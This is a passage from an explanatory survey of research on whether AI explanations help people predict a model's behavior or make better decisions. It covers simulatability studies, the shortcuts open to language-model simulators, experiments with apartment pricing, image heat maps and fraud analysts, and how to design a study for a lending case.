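Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors gave the wrong answer after seeing it, though some of the predictors may have been wrong beforehand. In the ten models for which the paper breaks down the figures, between 6% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the failures. A predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% for the explanations.

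### People gain less than model judges

Mayne and colleagues used no human predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used both people and models. They took yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and altered each one in seven ways. One alteration changed a key word, so "car" might become "sports car", and another added a relevant fact. Language models produced three sets of altered questions.

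The 28 human participants predicted the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% of the time with them. Each figure covers 700 predictions, so the difference is 14 correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. Yet the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when they had the explanations.

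The participants' notes suggest that they predicted the model well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the altered question, and less well when it contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that distracted someone from a correct prediction.

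Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15, far more than the two-point gain for human participants. The gains are not directly comparable, because the model judges' results cover three explained models and a wider set of questions than the participants saw. The judges also had to decide whether the answer could be inferred at all, so explanations may have raised their accuracy partly by making them guess more often.

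On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance when there are only two possible answers. A gain among model judges is therefore poor evidence of a gain among people. Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and model judges. Average accuracy did rise for both, but the claim overstates the human result.

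### Language models as participants

Researchers use model judges because studies with people are slow and expensive, and each one can compare only a few explainers. An earlier approach, SimEvals, trained algorithms on the information that study participants would see. Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed using the algorithms' accuracy to help plan studies with people. Such an algorithm is closer to the ideal decoder than to a participant because it can train on far more examples than a person would study.

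*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations that describe a model's internal computations in terms of concepts. Its simulator is a language model that learns from examples in its prompt. The simulator receives a description of the task and some examples with the explained model's predictions, then predicts that model's outputs for new inputs without any explanations. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, model, explainer and other settings for about $7. Even so, they present simulators as an approximation that can show where a human study would be worthwhile.

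A simulator may also be able to do the classification task itself, in which case it doesn't need the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave simulators only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The simulators still predicted the model's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The model had misclassified half of the test inputs, so a simulator that solved the task perfectly would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it had to reproduce at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Apparently the same inputs were hard for both the simulators and the model.

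Adding concepts, attributions or written reasons usually raised the scores, but only slightly. In one test, the model had to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from their short biographies. One explainer described "dentist" with relevant terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that class. The simulator's average accuracy was 71.2% with either explainer.

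*ConSim* replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1" to keep simulators from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues show that this creates another shortcut. They built a trivial explainer whose only concepts are the class names, so it explains a prediction of "Class 1" with the concept "surgeon". The simulator can then infer what the label means and classify the biographies itself. The trivial explainer beat every real one, although it gives no information about how the model distinguishes surgeons from dentists.

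These results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, and larger ones might use the explanations better. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where solving the task directly was harder. Poché and colleagues recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks, including more of the model's errors in the test, comparing several simulators, and adding a trivial explainer that reveals the labels. If the trivial explainer scores highest, the ranking of the others can't be trusted.

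The direct shortcut is less of a threat to Mayne and colleagues' positive result, because their predictors could solve the task directly both with and without the explanation, and the result is the difference between the two conditions. If anything, the shortcut would shrink that difference, since it leaves less for an explanation to add. Their two strongest predictors gained about five points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

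### Does simulatability measure faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues argue that simulatability measures faithfulness. If an explanation truly describes a model's criteria, someone who reads it should be able to predict the model's answers to related questions. They compare this with LIME, which chooses its explanation by how well it predicts the model's output near the input. Consistency is also based on prediction. On this view, simulatability differs from other measures of faithfulness mainly in who makes the predictions.

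Hong and Roth treat people's ability to predict the model as a measure of an explanation's usefulness. They say an explanation can improve people's predictions without faithfully describing the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also separates faithfulness from utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal. It cites Hase and Bansal's study under utility.

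The example of the lender that refuses by postcode supports this second view. Because the refused applicants are exactly those with high debt, the false explanation "high debt" would let people predict every decision on real applications. Test cases drawn from real records, like those Mayne and colleagues use, wouldn't expose the error.

Faithful explanations can also fail the test. A complete list of a lending model's 400 trees is faithful, but nobody could use it to predict a decision by hand. A low gain may mean that the explanation is false, that the reader couldn't follow it, or that the reader could already predict the model without it.

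I think simulatability measures how useful explanations are for prediction, and gives only one-sided evidence about faithfulness. If people predict the model better with the explanations, borrowed explanations do worse, and the tester has ruled out leaks, then the explanations contain some true information about the model's behavior on inputs like those in the test. A lack of improvement shows much less. A lender that wants to know whether its letters are accurate should test them against the model directly, and use tests with people to find out whether applicants can understand them.

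Even if the letters help predictors do much better on average, an individual applicant may still have received a misleading one.

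## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

A loan officer who can predict the model's output perfectly may still lend to the wrong people, because the model is sometimes wrong. If a lender shows its officers explanations to help them make better loans, it has to test the quality of those loans. In this kind of experiment, people make a real or realistic decision, and researchers measure how good the decision was rather than how well people can predict the model (simulatability).

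To test whether explanations help, we need to compare loan officers who see the model's recommendation and an explanation with officers who see only the recommendation. If the comparison group sees neither, the recommendation alone could account for any improvement. The test should also include the model's own decisions. If the model alone does better than officers with explanations, the lender might do better to follow it.

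### Showing people the model itself

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's actual formula, so the explanation's faithfulness was not in doubt. In the first experiment, one group had no model. The other four saw the same predictions on ordinary apartments, from a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either visible or hidden.

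People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone, so following it more closely would have improved their results.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

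In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves toward the model's prediction as a share of the initial gap. If a person first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, the weight is 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature model. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's errors about as well as everyone else.

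Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted the earlier participants from the unusual number of bathrooms, and that making their own estimate first had led people to look at it. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again than those who didn't, but with it the difference was no longer significant. This fits the explanation, although such an obvious hint might have narrowed the difference whatever its cause.

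### Heat maps and similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether an image classifier had labeled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two were heat maps computed from the classifier, one by GradCAM and the other by extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the label. The third was a map from a separate program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The fourth showed three training pictures with the predicted label, chosen because the classifier represented them most similarly to the picture being judged.

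The pictures came from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object and animal, or from a collection of 120 dog breeds. The table gives the average accuracy of participants in each group:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
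| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, participants shown similar pictures did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or the map of the prominent object. On dogs, participants shown similar pictures or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those given no explanation. The classifier mislabeled about two thirds of the test pictures, half of which the researchers had altered to fool it. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's average on the dogs.

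To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, Nguyen and colleagues weighted the unaltered pictures by how often each type occurs. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people shown heat maps reached up to 88.8%. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and only people shown similar pictures did better, at 82.9%. People had less to add to the classifier on dogs because few can distinguish 120 breeds, while most know what everyday objects look like.

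The researchers also checked whether three common automatic scores could predict how well people would do. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. These scores measure whether a map marks the object people drew a box around, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The correlations also cover only pictures the classifier got right, so they don't show whether a map with a high score helps people catch errors.

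A smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers gave 76.7% for similar pictures and 68.0% for GradCAM. With five or six people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Professionals might use explanations better than people recruited online. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three fraud analysts who review online purchases that a model is unsure about. The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation too. The explanations listed six features chosen by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an explainer for tree-based models.

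With the transaction details alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took an average of 60 seconds. Adding the model's score cut the time to 45 seconds but lowered accuracy to 51%, which is about chance because half of the transactions were fraudulent. With explanations as well, accuracy was between 57% and 60%. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and the analysts were still more accurate without the model.

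*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a design closer to their normal work. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the real review queue, and the analysts could escalate a difficult case to a senior colleague. The experiment had seven conditions with 500 transactions each. Two were placebos, whose explanations listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp.

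They also counted blocking a legitimate $100 order as an $80 loss, because the customer might give up on the purchase or stop using the shop. They counted letting through a fraudulent $100 order as a $300 loss. Their main measure, regret, is the total loss as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned, including future purchases.

| The analysts saw | Regret (best: low) | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
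|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Also SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

No explanation significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, and the real explanations did no better than the placebos. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts still said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, versus 24% with only the score.

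Accuracy is a poor measure of decision quality here. Approving every transaction would have been 85% accurate, higher than any row in the table, but its regret would have been about 13%, also higher than any row, if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value. In the table, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret.

The experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit than a small one, because it had only three analysts and about 75 fraudulent transactions per condition. The analysts also went through the conditions in order, with SHAP as the first explainer and the placebos last, so they may have been faster with the placebos because they had learned to ignore explanations.

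### Why a faithful explanation may not help

An explanation can be too long to be useful. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors, both in predicting the model's output and in estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but the result is consistent with their account of information overload.

Some explanations don't give people the information they need to make their decision. An attribution of +24 to income explains why an applicant's score is 80, but a loan officer needs to know whether the applicant will repay, and perhaps whether the income figure is correct. The heat maps had a similar problem. When the classifier labeled a bee eater as a lorikeet, a map that marked the bird gave people no reason to doubt the label. Pictures of real lorikeets did, because lorikeets have a blue and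 orange pattern that this bird lacked. The pictures would have helped even if they had revealed nothing about how the classifier chose its label.

An explanation may also repeat what people already know from the case and the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model relied on the same signals as the analysts. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalyzed a 2021 experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and changed accuracy by at most two points.

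Finally, an explanation may make people trust a model's outputs more, whether they are right or wrong. Following a model when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct recommendations that officers accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 60%. If the model is right 80% of the time, the officers' accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, even though they catch 40% of its errors instead of 60%. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same change lowers their accuracy from 72% to 70%. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people accept the classifier's wrong labels for the dog pictures altered to fool it.

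### When an unfaithful explanation helps

Any text or picture that made officers accept more recommendations would produce the same increase from 76% to 80%, whether or not it was a true explanation. Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2019 experiment in which people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 10.

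The map of the most prominent object was made without using the classifier. Even so, on ordinary ImageNet pictures, people who saw the map were on average at least two points more accurate than people who saw only the classifier's confidence. The people who saw the map rejected labels more often than the other groups did, which helped them when the classifier was wrong.

Faithfulness matters even when explanations improve decisions on average, because the improvement can disappear if the model changes. Suppose an explanation only encourages loan officers to agree with the model. If a recession lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the explanation starts to do harm, and the officers can't see from it that the model has changed.

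A false explanation can also hide a specific fault in the model. At the lender that refuses by postcode, explanations that attribute refusals to high debt may work well until someone with little debt applies from a refused postcode. The model refuses her too, and the officers have been taught to look for the cause in her debt rather than her postcode.

The lender can get the same benefit honestly. If officers reject too many good recommendations, it can tell them how often the model is right. If officers don't look closely enough at the application, it can ask them to make their own estimate before they see the model's, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest.

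### How much an explanation could add

Before running an experiment, a lender can estimate how much an explanation could possibly help. Guo and colleagues start with a stated decision. There is an action $a$, such as granting a loan, an unknown fact $s$, such as whether the applicant will repay, and a value $u(a,s)$ for each combination. If $V$ is the information available, the best average result anyone could achieve with it is

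$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V\big]\Big].$$

This is the result for an ideal decision-maker, who knows how the information relates to the unknown fact and always takes the action with the best expected value. The result is $R_\varnothing$ with no information about individual cases and $R_X$ with all the information on the application form, $X$.

An explainer computes its explanation from the application and the prediction. The ideal decision-maker already has both, so the explanation adds nothing, however faithful it is. It can help only people who don't make full use of that information. Better use of the application could add at most $R_X - R_\varnothing$.

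Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender £1,000, a default costs it £3,000 and a refusal earns nothing. Of 100 applicants, 80 would repay. The information on the form separates them into a safer group of 75, of whom 72 would repay, and a riskier group of 25, of whom 8 would repay. The ideal officer lends to everyone in the safer group and nobody in the riskier one. Real officers, who see the form and the model's recommendation but no explanation, make a few mistakes in both groups.

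| Decisions | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 100 | 80 | 20 | £200 |
| Officers without explanations | 75 | 69 | 6 | £510 |
| Ideal use of the form | 75 | 72 | 3 | £630 |

Using the form perfectly is worth £430 per application more than lending to everyone. But the officers already get £310 of this, so an explanation can add at most £120. (Guo and colleagues calculate this remainder by giving the officers' decisions to an ideal decision-maker, who may overrule them. Here that changes nothing, because the applicants the officers refused would lose money as a group.)

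The lender now runs the experiment, and officers with explanations earn £540 per application. The explanations added £30, a quarter of the most they could have added. If the time an officer spends reading them costs more than £30 per application, the lender should leave them out. If the officers had already been earning £625 without explanations, the lender could have skipped the experiment.

The bound assumes that $X$ includes everything the officers know. If they also speak to applicants, they may learn things that aren't on the form and do better than $R_X$. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the officers' own decisions to $X$ as a rough record of what they know.

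Estimating $R_X$ is also difficult when every application is different. If each application occurs only once in the data, the ideal decision-maker can look up whether that applicant repaid and will seem perfect, which makes the bound too high. Evaluators can correct for this by grouping similar applications and checking the result on data not used to form the groups. Unrepeated cases had the opposite effect on estimates of consistency, making them too low.

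The same method explains why results vary between tasks. People who judged hotel reviews without help used only about a fifth of the available information, so they had plenty of room to improve. In a newer test, the language model Qwen3-14B stood in for a human auditor and judged whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Descriptions of five patterns in the other model's internal activity raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by four percentage points, far less than if it had used them ideally.

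### Designing a study

The task should resemble the real decision, including how often the model is wrong. If half the recommendations in a test are wrong, people who distrust the model will do better than they would in ordinary work. In lending, a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a test that uses only past loans will contain few of the applicants its model recommends refusing. The lender may need records from a period when it lent more freely.

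For the comparison, the lender could randomly assign officers to four groups:

- the application only
- the application and the recommendation
- the application, the recommendation and the real explanation
- the application, the recommendation and a placebo explanation that looks the same

The lender should also calculate how well the model would have done alone. Using a separate group of officers for each condition is safer than showing every condition to the same officers, because people remember what they learn. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula made first estimates closer to the model's prediction, before they saw that prediction. If there are too few officers for separate groups, the lender should at least vary the order of the conditions.

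The number of decisions needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent decisions, where $p$ is the typical accuracy. For a five-point improvement on an accuracy of around 75%, this is 1,200. Jesus and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of 15 points, so it is unsurprising that gains of between five and nine points were not significant.

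Decisions by the same officer aren't independent, because some officers are better than others. If each officer makes $m$ decisions and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 40 decisions per officer and a correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises from 1,200 decisions per group to 3,540, or 89 officers per group. A lender with only a dozen officers can still learn whether explanations help those officers, but it shouldn't expect the result to apply to others.

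Researchers should choose the main outcome, the main comparison and the rules for excluding data before the experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses in advance. In the second fraud experiment, the researchers set the costs of errors partly by consulting the analysts after the experiment had ended. LIME came first on accuracy and last on regret, so a less careful team could have chosen whichever result it preferred. For the loan study, the main outcome could be profit per application after subtracting the cost of the officers' time. The lender should also report how often officers accepted correct recommendations and how often they accepted wrong ones, because average profit can rise even when over-reliance increases.
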